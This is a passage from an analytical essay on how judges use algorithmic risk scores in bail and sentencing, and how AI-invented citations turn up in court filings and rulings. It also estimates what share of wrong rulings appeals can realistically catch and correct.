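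In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report that the tool led to no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. If judges had followed it strictly, they would have locked up fewer people overall but given young people longer sentences.

Appeals courts would rarely review any of these departures. A Virginia judge who sentences outside the state's guideline range must explain why in writing. But a recommendation for diversion only widens that range, so a judge who ignores it and imposes the usual prison term has still complied and does not have to explain. Virginia's sentencing statute also prevents defendants from appealing a judge's failure to follow the guidelines. The racial pattern is visible only across many cases. A Black defendant who was treated more harshly than similar white defendants would have a lawful sentence and an accurate score, and could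 not see how the judge had treated the others.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Virginia's judges, like the commissioners in Dane County, received the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to know which influenced them. Kentucky offers a way to separate the two effects. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976. Under the version in force from March 2011, a total of up to five points meant low risk, six to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how the score was calculated.

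Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the policy change. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for the people covered by the recommendation. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright estimated that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the line between moderate and high risk.

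This is a large effect, given that the recommendation gave most judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges can shift the blame to the official recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspected something similar in Virginia, where a separate tool for sex offenders allowed judges to impose longer sentences on people with high scores. Sentences fell overall after the state adopted it, perhaps because low scores gave judges political cover to be lenient.

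If that explanation is right, the warnings that Wisconsin has required since *Loomis* address only part of the problem. They give judges reasons to doubt the score, but a judge who follows a recommendation as protection against blame may not believe the score anyway. The effect can also work in the opposite direction, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain them risks more blame than before.

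Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that found racial disparities in release grew under the tool, while the total number of releases did not rise. A big change in bail decisions may therefore have done little to reduce the number of people in jail.

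A judge can also disregard a tool almost completely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 15 Pennsylvania judges, of 86 approached, about resistance to the state's sentencing risk tool. Interviews with 15 volunteers can't show how common that resistance is, but a court's purchase of a tool is poor evidence of how much its judges rely on it.

### The database of invented citations

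No court keeps comparable records for chatbots. The nearest substitute is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI is only alleged. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

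Nearly all of the entries concern parties and their lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and sorted its 1,492 American entries:

| Who relied on the invented material | American entries |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers, including entries that also name a judge | 587 |
| Others, such as judges, experts and prosecutors | About 20 |

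These figures don't give a separate total for judges because some entries name both a lawyer and a judge. Of the 50 most recent decisions Charlotin listed in early May 2026 and the 50 most recent at the end of that month, three have entries that name a judge. Two are the Georgia murder case *Payne* and India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, which was still an allegation at the time. The third is *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeals court reversed a judgment on 28 May and sent the case back. The entry attributes a nonexistent case and a misstated legal rule to both the lawyer and the judge. Another entry names an arbitrator whose award a Quebec court annulled for relying on nonexistent authorities.

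Judges' actual share of invented citations may differ from three in 100, because an opponent or a judge can expose an invented case in a brief, but one in a ruling usually stays hidden unless a losing party looks it up. Canada's National Magazine notes that counts of this kind include only what judges catch and write about. It also mentions a Quebec Superior Court ruling that appears to cite fictitious cases, which a newspaper brought to light. Nobody has established whether AI generated them.

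The totals also depend on how easy it is to search a court's decisions. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is strong partly because court information is more accessible there. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the American entries at about 720 from federal courts and 340 from state courts. State courts handle the great majority of American cases, so federal courts are very unlikely to see twice as many invented citations, but they publish more of their rulings in searchable form. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). Britain has about a fifth of America's population but, on these counts, about a fifteenth of its cases. That could reflect more careful lawyers, fewer published rulings or the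 different habits of the two researchers.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He told Robert that better AI models were largely responsible. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

He may be right about the models, but recent quarters always look low at first because he keeps finding older decisions. His 2026 figures, including 117 for the unfinished fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. That leaves about 940 of the 2,334 decisions from before 2026, if he sorts them by date of decision. The database held 712 in the last days of 2025, so he must have found more than 200 of them after the year ended. If the third quarter grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500. The first quarter may also grow, but probably by less, so much of the decline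 could disappear.

A real decline would not necessarily mean fewer errors either. If models now invent fewer cases but misquote or misdescribe more real ones, the recorded count will fall faster than the actual number of mistakes, because those errors are harder to catch.

The more basic difficulty is that the same count could reflect very different rates of detection. If courts expose 20 rulings in which a judge relied on invented authority, there might be 25 such rulings in total, of which courts catch 80%, or 2,000, of which they catch 1%. Adding more entries to the database would not show which is closer to the truth.

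### How many errors an appeal could reach

To estimate the share of wrong rulings that appeals correct, a × d, we need both the appeal rate for wrong rulings (a) and the higher court's detection rate (d). Official statistics provide neither number. Courts can count the appeals they receive and the appeals that succeed, but they have no list of the wrong rulings that nobody appealed.

A reversal rate is also easy to mistake for d. In the hypothetical court described earlier, appeals judges correct 24 rulings in 120 appeals, a reversal rate of 20%, but they catch 80% of the errors that come before them. A low reversal rate may mean that the trial judges are good, that the appeals judges miss a lot or that many people appeal without good grounds.

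Figures on who takes part in a case are more useful, because they put a rough ceiling on the share of wrong rulings that appeals can reach. In the Virginia records, juries decided about 2% of felony convictions and judges decided about 10% after a trial. The rest came from guilty pleas, and defendants who plead guilty give up most grounds of appeal. If wrong rulings are equally common in trial and plea cases, appeals can reach little more than 12% of them. In Los Angeles debt cases, the ceiling is about 6%, because only 6% of defendants respond and the others rarely appeal. Those who never respond can ask the trial court to set the judgment aside, but they have to know about it first.

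The table multiplies these ceilings by three assumed detection rates. The highest rate might suit a citation to an invented case, the middle rate a factual error that the trial record can disprove, and the lowest rate a judge's undue deference to a score. The last row uses the 90% appeal rate assumed earlier for a case that affects thousands of people.

| Type of case | Highest plausible a | Errors corrected if d is 90% | If d is 50% | If d is 10% |
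|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felony convictions, Virginia | 12% | 10.8% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Debt collection, Los Angeles | 6% | 5.4% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Case of major public interest (assumed) | 90% | 81% | 45% | 9% |

The ceilings in the first two rows are probably too high. Many people who contest a case and lose still don't appeal, and courts may well make more mistakes when nobody argues the other side. Bail has no comparable ceiling because detention disputes often become moot before an appeal is decided.

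The last row also weakens the case for relying on appeals where the public interest is greatest. Wealthy parties and good lawyers can raise a to 90%, but they can't raise d much if the error leaves no trace in the ruling. On these assumptions, appeals would leave 91% of the hardest errors uncorrected even in the cases that get the most attention.

None of this evidence separates AI-assisted rulings from others. Jaitley and colleagues counted judges rather than rulings, and a judge who uses AI every week might use it in one ruling or in 50. To measure a and d directly, researchers would need to check a random sample of rulings against the cited sources and the trial record, find out which ones involved AI, and then see which of the wrong ones reached a higher court. The Los Angeles audit of default judgments did the first step for one kind of case.

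The full study would have to be very large. If 2% of AI-assisted rulings were wrong and people appealed 5% of those, a sample of 2,000 rulings would contain about 40 wrong ones, and about two of those would reach an appeals court. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often appeals judges catch an error. To find 50 such cases, the researchers would have to check about 50,000 rulings.
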